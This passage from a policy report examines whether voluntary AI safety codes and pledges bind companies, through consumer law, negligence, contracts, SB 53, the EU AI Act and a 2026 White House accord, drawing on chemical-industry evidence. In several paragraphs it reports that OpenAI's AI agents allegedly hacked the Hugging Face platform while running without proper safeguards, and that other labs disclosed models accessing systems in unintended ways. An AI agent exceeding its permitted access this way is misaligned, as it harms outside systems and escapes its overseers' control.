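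Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. A panel less worried about superintelligence might well have given higher grades. But readers who distrust the grades can still check the main finding by comparing the old and new versions of each company's framework.

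Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, since a company that publishes its models' weights can still write down which risks would stop it from doing so.

The overall grades are also a poor measure of adherence to any one code. They cover topics that most of the codes don't mention, such as military work and plans for controlling superintelligent systems. Companies also get credit for signing, because the information-sharing grade includes indicators for the G7 reports, the European code and the Seoul commitments. It would therefore be circular to cite the high grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that companies which join these schemes behave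 better. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

### Deployers

This evidence is mainly about companies that develop models. There is much less on whether deployers keep their promises, although they probably make up a large share of the signatories to Canada's code. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for giving the same commitments to companies with very different roles. A study would make the same mistake if it scored a bank on red-teaming a model it had rented.

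One of the managers' measures, identifying AI systems as AI, would be very easy to test. A researcher could message the public chatbot of every Canadian signatory that has one, ask about a bill or a delivery, and record whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI before answering. With at most 46 signatories, this would take a few days. The researcher could also look for a way to report a harmful answer, since managers have promised to monitor their systems, including through third-party feedback channels.

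A bank could pass both tests without ever reading the complaints. To check, the researcher could report a real error, wait a month, and ask the chatbot the same question again. If the answer was still wrong, the bank would need to explain why, though the fault might lie with a developer that had never signed the code.

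## What can hold a signatory to its promise

A bank that signed Canada's code and then ignored every complaint about its chatbot would face no penalty under the code, but it could still lose customers, a contract or a lawsuit. The code is voluntary only in the sense that a company may decline to sign it. Similarly, a shop doesn't have to advertise a money-back guarantee, but it can get into trouble if it advertises one and then refuses refunds.

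Canada's code doesn't change existing legal obligations, and a judge can't enforce it like a statute. A judge can still treat a signature as evidence of what a company told people and what it knew it ought to do.

### Reputation

Bad publicity can hold a signatory to its promise without any legal test, but only if someone notices the broken promise, cares about it and has another supplier to turn to. In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, although it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. Critics complained, and Google published a short card about three weeks later. It didn't accept that it had broken a promise, because it had called the release experimental.

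The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) cites a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three-quarters of Americans said AI companies haven't done enough to prevent major damage. Such general distrust puts little pressure on any one signatory, because a customer who thinks all the companies are equally careless has no reason to leave the one that broke its promise.

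### Contracts and public purchasing

In the United States and in Canada outside Quebec, a contract generally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange. A company that signs a government code usually gets nothing definite in return, so the signature alone is unlikely to create a contract. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Canadian common-law courts are more reluctant to let people sue on that basis.

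A customer can make a code's measures enforceable by copying them into its contract with the developer. A bank that did this could claim its losses or end the contract if the developer failed to act on incident reports. The bank's own customers might still be unable to sue the developer, because they aren't parties to the contract.

Factory workers in several countries sued Walmart for failing to enforce a code of conduct on working conditions that its suppliers had agreed to. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), a federal appeals court rejected their claim because the suppliers had made their promises to Walmart, and Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised to do so.

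Governments can use their own purchasing in the same way. Under Canada's Federal Contractors Program, many larger employers that win federal contracts worth at least $1 million must agree to work towards employment equity, and the government can bar those that don't from bidding. The government could also make the AI code a condition of its contracts, but it would have to replace words like "proportionate" with terms that a contracting officer could check.

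The False Claims Act also makes American government contractors liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties, if they knowingly make a false claim for government money and the falsehood was material to payment. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. An AI company that lied about safety tests required by its contract could face a similar case, but the law is no help if the tests aren't in the contract.

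### Misleading claims

Consumer-protection law is probably the most direct way to enforce a public promise, because it covers what a company tells people. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and would matter to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

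In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Google that partly concerned a voluntary code. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep them out of its targeted advertising, then placed tracking cookies on their computers. The FTC also cited Google's claim to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members promise to disclose how they collect data. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability. The FTC could demand that much because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case, whereas a first offence often leads only to an order to stop.

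Canada's Competition Act prohibits companies from promoting a product or business interest with claims that are false or misleading in a material respect. Courts and the Competition Tribunal consider a claim's general impression as well as its literal meaning. In 2020, Facebook paid a $9 million penalty to settle the Competition Bureau's concerns about its privacy claims. Since June 2025, private parties have also been able to ask the Tribunal for permission to bring deceptive marketing cases.

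If a bank's website stated that its chatbot "follows Canada's voluntary code" but nobody at the bank monitored the chatbot, the bank would be at real risk under this law. The case would be weaker if the bank's name appeared only on the government's list, which doesn't specify the systems or measures the bank had in mind. In that case, a regulator would first have to show that the bank had made a public claim at all.

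Vague promises are also hard to prove false. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the ethics code he had publicly endorsed. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee compliance. That was a securities case, but a company accused of breaking a promise to take "appropriate" precautions would make much the same argument to a consumer regulator. This gives companies a reason to prefer loosely worded codes.

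### Negligence

Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue for negligence whether or not the company signed a code. In general, the claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

A code is most relevant to the standard of care. In *Ryan v. Victoria (City)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that reasonable conduct depends on how likely and serious the harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent. Judges may also consider industry practice and regulatory standards. A claimant could therefore cite Canada's code as evidence that sensible companies monitor their chatbots, and could perhaps do so even when suing a company that never signed it.

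Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. An AI developer that did everything in a weak code could be held liable for the same reason.

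An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal awarded the passenger about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada isn't a signatory to the code, and the passenger's claim didn't depend on it.

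A company that publishes a code about other people's safety doesn't automatically owe those people a legal duty of care. Loblaw, a Canadian retailer, bought clothes made in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Loblaw had adopted standards for its suppliers and paid for an audit of the factory, but the audit didn't cover the building's structure. In *Das v. George Weston* (2018), Ontario's Court of Appeal, applying Bangladeshi law, upheld the dismissal of the victims' claim for lack of a duty of care.

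A company's records of what it knew can matter as much as its promises. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its systems attacked the Hugging Face platform. A claimant would want documents recording such concerns to show that the harm was foreseeable. A risk assessment written for a code can serve the same purpose, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to write down less.

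### The European code's legal standing

The European code for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. Providers can use the code to show that they meet those duties only until official technical standards are available. Providers that follow neither the code nor the standards must demonstrate compliance to the European Commission by other means.

Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Microsoft are among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. It therefore has to explain for itself how it meets all the duties that apply to its models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to do the same for transparency and copyright.

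The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum would be roughly $5 billion.

The Commission can't fine a company merely for breaking the code. If a signatory sends the AI Office its risk framework after nine business days instead of five, the Commission can fine it only after finding that it also violated the Act, for example by failing to manage a systemic risk or refusing a request for documents. Signing still has legal value, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

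The first few months of these powers are a poor guide to how strictly the Commission will use them, because a case can begin with a request for documents that the public never hears about. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's law and the OpenAI lawsuits

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish risk frameworks and follow them. Developers choose most of the safeguards themselves, but the law can then hold them to those choices. If a company's framework says that an outside team will test whether every new model could help someone make biological weapons, skipping the test may break the law.

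The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The companies with the heaviest duties each have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

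A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore doesn't prevent the kind of retreat that reviewers criticised in July 2026. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The attack on Hugging Face led to two lawsuits in San Francisco. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the first on 29 September 2026, accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

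The nonprofit also cites a new section of the state's Civil Code, under which a defendant that developed or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section. Duball links the nonprofit's argument to SB 53, the frontier AI law, but the Civil Code section is separate from that law, and private parties can't sue for penalties under SB 53.

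The attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November, after a formal investigation and a subpoena. His office accused OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims include deceptive safety statements and public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with a right the public shares (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Bonta also accused the company of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

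OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). That reply might help its reputation, but *The T.J. Hooper* suggests it would be a weak defence to a negligence claim.

Bonta's office didn't mention SB 53 or OpenAI's published framework in its opening summary of the case, so the case may not become the first test of that law. The deception claim could still do more to hold companies to voluntary codes than a case under SB 53 would. If California wins on that claim, companies everywhere will have to be more careful about what they promise, including those too small for SB 53 to cover.

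### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI.

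Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. The reproduced text sets out four "layers of controls and audits" but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to some deadlines with a White House task force.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Deadline added in December |
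|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
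| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The wording about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents.

The accord mainly covers three of the six principles in Canada's code, which are accountability, safety and monitoring, and part of a fourth, validity and robustness. None of the accord's four layers concerns fairness, training data, marking AI content or telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The companies expect their controls to give the public "confidence", but the reports go to the board, and the accord doesn't call for publishing them.

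The accord is stronger on unreleased models than the White House commitments of 2023. Its controls apply "during training and deployment", with no separate list for public releases, so they cover models still in training. It is less certain that they cover a finished model that only its developer's staff use, because the developer could argue that it hasn't deployed the model.

Board-level review is also new among the American codes. Directors can question executives and see documents that the public can't. But the committee's independence may be limited in practice, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and could replace directors who blocked a launch.

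The accord sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of the models but, as Duball pointed out, not the FTC. The FTC is the obvious federal agency to act if a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force, so the administration knows the option exists. State attorneys general could bring a similar case without the administration's approval.

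Supporters see the accord as a quick first step. Zuckerberg described it as "a start", and Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation. Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*), of the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Vice President JD Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

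Critics mostly object to who is in charge. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, responded to such concerns by saying that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done, which is also true of most of the routes described above.

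Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also criticized the audit promise, writing of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asking who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but the question is fair because a company that may choose any evaluator can choose an undemanding one.

Unlike Canada's measure on audits, the accord includes a duty to fix problems, which Miranda Bogen had called for. But it has no standards of measurement and no channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, both of which were also on Bogen's list, reported by Rubio-Licht before the signing.

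Congress could turn some of this into law. OpenAI supports a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers of the most advanced models to embed outside evaluators. But Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, has called consensus "elusive".

The December deadlines make parts of the accord much easier to check. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and can report any refusal to answer. The promise about the board is weaker, because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one on 31 December and still be waiting for its findings a year later.

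## Whether codes change behaviour without enforcement

A signatory adheres to a code if it does what the code asks. The code's effect is the difference between what the signatory does and what it would have done without the code. Suppose a bank signed Canada's code in 2024, and its chatbot now tells every customer that it is an AI. The bank adheres to that measure, but if the chatbot had been doing so since 2022, the code had no effect on it.

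Careful companies have good reason to sign a code, because they already comply with it and can get some credit for little extra work. Every signatory could therefore follow a code that has had no effect on their behaviour. If none of the signatories tested their systems before signing and half of them do now, the code could have had a large effect despite poor adherence.

It is hard to tell whether the American commitments of 2023 changed what companies did. After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that companies would probably have worked on many of the promised subjects anyway. Salesforce, for example, reported better red-teaming and less toxic output from one feature, but a software company might well have wanted both without a pledge. Wang and colleagues, who scored the companies' adherence, recommended that signatories publish a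 report after about six months, partly to clarify whether the commitments had changed their behaviour.

Such reports would help, but companies have an interest in what the reports show. A company has reason to exaggerate how much it changed if it wants credit for signing, or to tell officials that it would have behaved well anyway if it wants to avoid regulation.

### Finding the right comparison

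The political scientist Kathryn Harrison explained in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2002) that an evaluator can compare companies' conduct with an earlier year, with what would have happened without the programme, or with what a different policy, such as a law, would have achieved. Comparison with an earlier year is the easiest and makes the programme look best.

Her main example is the American 33/50 programme. In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, with a national goal of a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. Companies could pledge any reduction and faced no penalty for missing it. Releases fell by 55%, but the programme may not have caused all of that reduction.

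| Reductions included | Share of total releases in the starting year |
|---|---|
| All companies, from 1988 to 1995 | 55% |
| All companies, from 1990 to 1995 | 47% |
| Participants only, from 1990 to 1995 | 32% |
| Participants' reductions beyond the non-participants' rate | 11% |

Even 11% probably overstates the programme's effect, because companies that already planned large reductions may have been the most eager to join, and an international treaty was phasing out two of the chemicals. Harrison concluded that the effect was below 11%, though probably above zero. A similar Canadian programme let each plant choose the year from which it measured its reductions. Participants claimed a 67% reduction by 1998, but about half of it predated the programme's launch in 1994.

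To estimate an AI code's effect, a researcher could compare signatories with similar non-signatories before and after the signing. Suppose the share of chatbots that identify themselves as AI rises from 60% to 85% among signatories and from 40% to 55% among the others. Signatories improved by 25 percentage points and the others by 15, so the best estimate of the code's effect is the difference, 10 points. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the code. The estimate would be too high if signatories were already planning to improve faster, and too low if non-signatories copied them.

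A government could avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing at random which companies to invite first. For example, it could invite 2,500 of 5,000 similar businesses and make the rest wait a year. Researchers should then compare everyone invited with everyone who had to wait, because looking only at those who signed would bring back self-selection. If 54% of the invited businesses monitored their chatbots and 50% of the others did, the invitation raised the rate by four points. If a quarter of the invited businesses signed, and the invitation worked only by getting them to sign, then signing raised the rate among those that did by 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16 points. Canada has enough businesses with chatbots for such a trial, but there are too few developers of advanced models worldwide to run one on them.

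### The case for codes without penalties

Optimists argue that companies gain from safety and public trust, that a code spreads good practice faster than a law, and that outsiders notice lapses. If so, most signatories will behave better even though nobody can fine them.

One objection to the claim about safety and trust is that a company which gains from being careful doesn't need a code. It may still gain from a code that makes its competitors more careful too, because companies in the same industry share a reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, the decade in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between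 chemical companies. But a careless company also shares the better reputation without earning it, which weakens the argument for a code.

Canada's experience supports the claim about speed, since the government finished its code within two months and never finished its law. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said the American commitments were a good first step because they were quick and flexible, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. But companies may not adopt a code as quickly as a government publishes it. ISED's guide for managers came about seventeen months after the code. A small firm might still first learn about red-teaming from a code, and could learn more from meetings with other signatories. That won't help if a company already knows what to do but doesn't want to pay for it.

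Outsiders can easily spot a missing document, as critics did when Google released a model without the promised report. But Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that when companies claim to have red-teamed a model thoroughly, outsiders don't know the results or exactly what the companies tested for. A better code would call for companies to publish both, but Canada's lets signatories keep most of their work private.

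### The case against them

Critics argue that the costly measures in a code mainly benefit people outside the company, that lapses are hard to detect, and that competitors gain an advantage by skipping the work. They also argue that a code can delay a more effective law.

The claim about who benefits holds for only some measures. When a retail chain pays for bias tests on its CV sorter, the benefit goes mostly to applicants it would otherwise have rejected. But when Quinn, the dealership's chatbot, offered too much for a car, the dealership lost about $7,000, so monitoring the chatbot's offers would have been in the dealership's own interest. A code without penalties should therefore do more to prevent wrong prices than unfair rejections.

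A code may itself make lapses harder to see, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Without a code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. If all of them sign the same text, careful and careless companies look alike, and after an accident a careless company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Employees or outside evaluators may still expose a company that only pretends to comply, but this depends on how much they can see and whether they are free to speak.

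Competition also tempts developers to skip measures. Six extra weeks of testing delay a launch by six weeks. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week, despite its promise to test models before release. But careful testing can also bring a commercial advantage. A bank might pay more for a well-tested model, as long as it can tell good testing from bad.

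Experimental evidence supports the claim about delay. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical economics paper, concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

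A code can also prepare the way for a law. California now requires large developers to publish and follow risk frameworks of the kind companies had voluntarily promised in Seoul. Canada's code may have made the lack of a law easier to tolerate, as the work of Malhotra and colleagues would suggest, but there is no good evidence that it caused the AI bill to fail.

### The threat of a law

Companies may follow a voluntary code because they fear something worse. The economists Segerson and Miceli analysed how such threats work in two papers, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

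In a simple version, a company accepts a code if

c < p × L

where c is the cost of following the code, p is the chance of a law if the company refuses, and L is what the law would cost the company. If the law would cost $10 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the company should accept a code costing up to $3 million. If the chance falls to 5%, it should accept a code costing only up to $500,000. A company might then keep its chatbot notices and drop its outside audit.

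Segerson and Miceli's full model also includes a regulator. The regulator and a single company can always find an agreement that benefits both, but how much the company does depends on how likely the law is. An agreement is therefore poor evidence that anything important will change. If the threat of the law is strong enough, the company may, but need not, do as much as would be best for society.

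The simple version assumes that following the code removes the threat of a law. If following it only reduces the chance of a law from 30% to 20%, doing so is worth 10% of $10 million, or $1 million.

Canada's code was meant as an interim measure until a law passed, not as a way to avoid one, so the motive for companies was to get a head start on complying with the law. Suppose a measure costs $2 million and the law would later require it anyway. If the law has an 80% chance of passing, the company's expected cost is already $1.6 million, so acting early adds only $400,000. If the chance is 5%, acting early adds $1.9 million.

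When the code came out, Baldridge and Sandhu wrote that the AI bill was likely to become law in early 2024. If the model is right, signatories kept the cheap measures and neglected the expensive ones after the bill died in January 2025. Nobody has published the data to test this. As the model would predict, the list of signatories didn't grow between March 2025 and June 2026, though the six organisations that joined two months after the bill died fit less well. Companies can sign without spending much, so neither fact reveals much about what they spend on safety.

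In the United States, President Trump's opposition to federal AI legislation should have a similar effect. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, predicted in FedScoop that companies would face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. By July 2026, four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause. This fits the model, but competition between the developers could explain it just as well. Companies also still face some threat from state laws and lawsuits, which may help explain why six technology companies still signed the White House accord in September 2026.

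Evidence from environmental policy suggests that the threat of regulation matters. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two-thirds of industry respondents said the main benefit of voluntary agreements was the chance to avoid or postpone regulation. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that companies joined the 33/50 programme partly because they expected less scrutiny from regulators, which they received. They also found that the programme reduced pollution, a more favourable verdict than Harrison's cautious estimate.

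A softer policy can also get credit for what a law achieved. Since 1993, a Canadian policy has required many industrial plants to report their toxic releases publicly, but not to reduce them. Among plants that reported every year, releases fell by 37% in five years. But when Harrison and a colleague excluded the pulp and paper industry, which faced new regulations, and one Quebec plant that had faced enforcement action, they found that releases from the remaining plants had risen by 7%. Releases might have risen further without public reporting, but the result is still a reason not to expect too much from transparency alone.

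### Leaving the work to others

A threat against a whole industry gives each company a reason to let its competitors make the required changes. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The government will tax both at $4 a unit unless they cut their combined emissions from 20 units to 16. A firm that emits e units earns 100 − (10 − e)² dollars before tax. Each cell shows firm A's profit after any tax, followed by firm B's.

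| | B takes part | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| A does not | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If B takes part, A earns $4 more by staying out. If B stays out, A earns $20 more by making the whole reduction itself than by letting the tax come in. In the stable result, one firm makes the whole reduction and the other makes none. The industry meets the target, but inefficiently. The two firms earn $184 in total, compared with $192 before tax if they had split the reduction equally.

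Free-riding doesn't always make a voluntary agreement fail. In Dawson and Segerson's general model, a group of firms takes part and meets the target while the others benefit for free. Segerson and Miceli find, however, that free-riding among several firms can make an agreement less likely.

Canada's AI code lacks the features that make the example work. It sets no industry-wide target, and no company knows that its own refusal to sign would lead to a law. The developer of a popular chatbot can stay out and still benefit from any public trust that the signatories create. The American accord is closer to the example because it involves only six companies. But it has no collective target either, and legislation from Congress is a much less predictable threat than a tax the government has already promised.

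### What happened in the chemical industry

The best evidence on codes without penalties comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association launched in 1989 and made a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose its own target. Every year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. When King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

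King and Lenox used public data on toxic releases from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of production. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, contrary to the usual worry that only careful companies sign. This could have made the programme look less effective than it was if dirty plants were harder to clean up, or more effective if they had more easy improvements left to make.

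The industry reduced its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but that trend alone doesn't show that Responsible Care worked, because members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With that method, only companies that joined or left during the period provide evidence of the programme's effect, and there were few of them. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm.

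Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join Responsible Care that wouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft gives the example of a company facing local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. The pressure might lead the company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, but it wouldn't directly change how much that plant pollutes.

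In the published study, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The estimate relies on the assumption that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make improvements cheaper at the company's other plants, which may not be quite true. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, also found no average reduction, but only some of its calculations showed an increase, of 7% to 9%. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

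Yet the same programme seems to have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading companies to join. The smaller one doesn't correct for differences between plants that the data don't record. The true figure is uncertain, but both methods found a reduction, and even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

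A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, so the company benefits from following advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. Much of the harm from pollution, by contrast, falls on the neighbours.

Outside checks don't always add much, either. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examined 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certifiers may have had little to add if members had already made the improvements that paid for themselves. The result doesn't show whether certification would have reduced pollution, which members had less reason of their own to cut.

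The nuclear industry had more success with self-regulation. The scholar Joseph Rees studied its programme and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the programme covered fewer companies, which competed less, and that a government regulator backed it. The industry's association twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later summary of the research, King wrote that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

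AI codes resemble early Responsible Care in that signatories mostly set their own targets, judge their own progress and face no penalty under the code. A similar pattern seems likely, with companies doing more about failures that cost them money, such as stolen models and wrong prices, than about harm to people who aren't their customers, such as rejected job applicants. The exact estimates don't carry over, because a chemical plant and a chatbot have little in common and a few AI developers attract far more publicity than most chemical firms did. The nuclear example only partly fits leading AI developers, which are few but compete fiercely. The European Commission is closer to the nuclear regulator's position than anything in Canada is.

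AI also lacks anything like the public record of toxic releases that made this research possible. If an AI code had the same effect as Responsible Care, researchers would struggle to detect it.

### An experiment with software developers

Even if a company means to keep its promises, its employees have to act on them. The ACM, a large professional association for computing, intends its code of ethics to guide ethical decisions in software development. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code changes what developers say they would do.

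The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and told the others that it rested on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced eleven decisions, such as whether to take company data home on a personal drive to finish some work, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

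The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven decisions, among either students or professionals. On the question about taking data home, for example, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code chose to stay late at work instead, as did 32 of the 34 who didn't see it.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. On a question about collecting user data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 44% of those who didn't. That gap could matter in practice, but with so few students it could also be due to chance. Among professionals, the gap on the same question was only about nine percentage points. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do with a deadline and a manager waiting. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical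 choices when they had a code, but others found no effect.

News of a real scandal may have more influence than a code. One situation presented to students resembled Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned that scandal was willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students were. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

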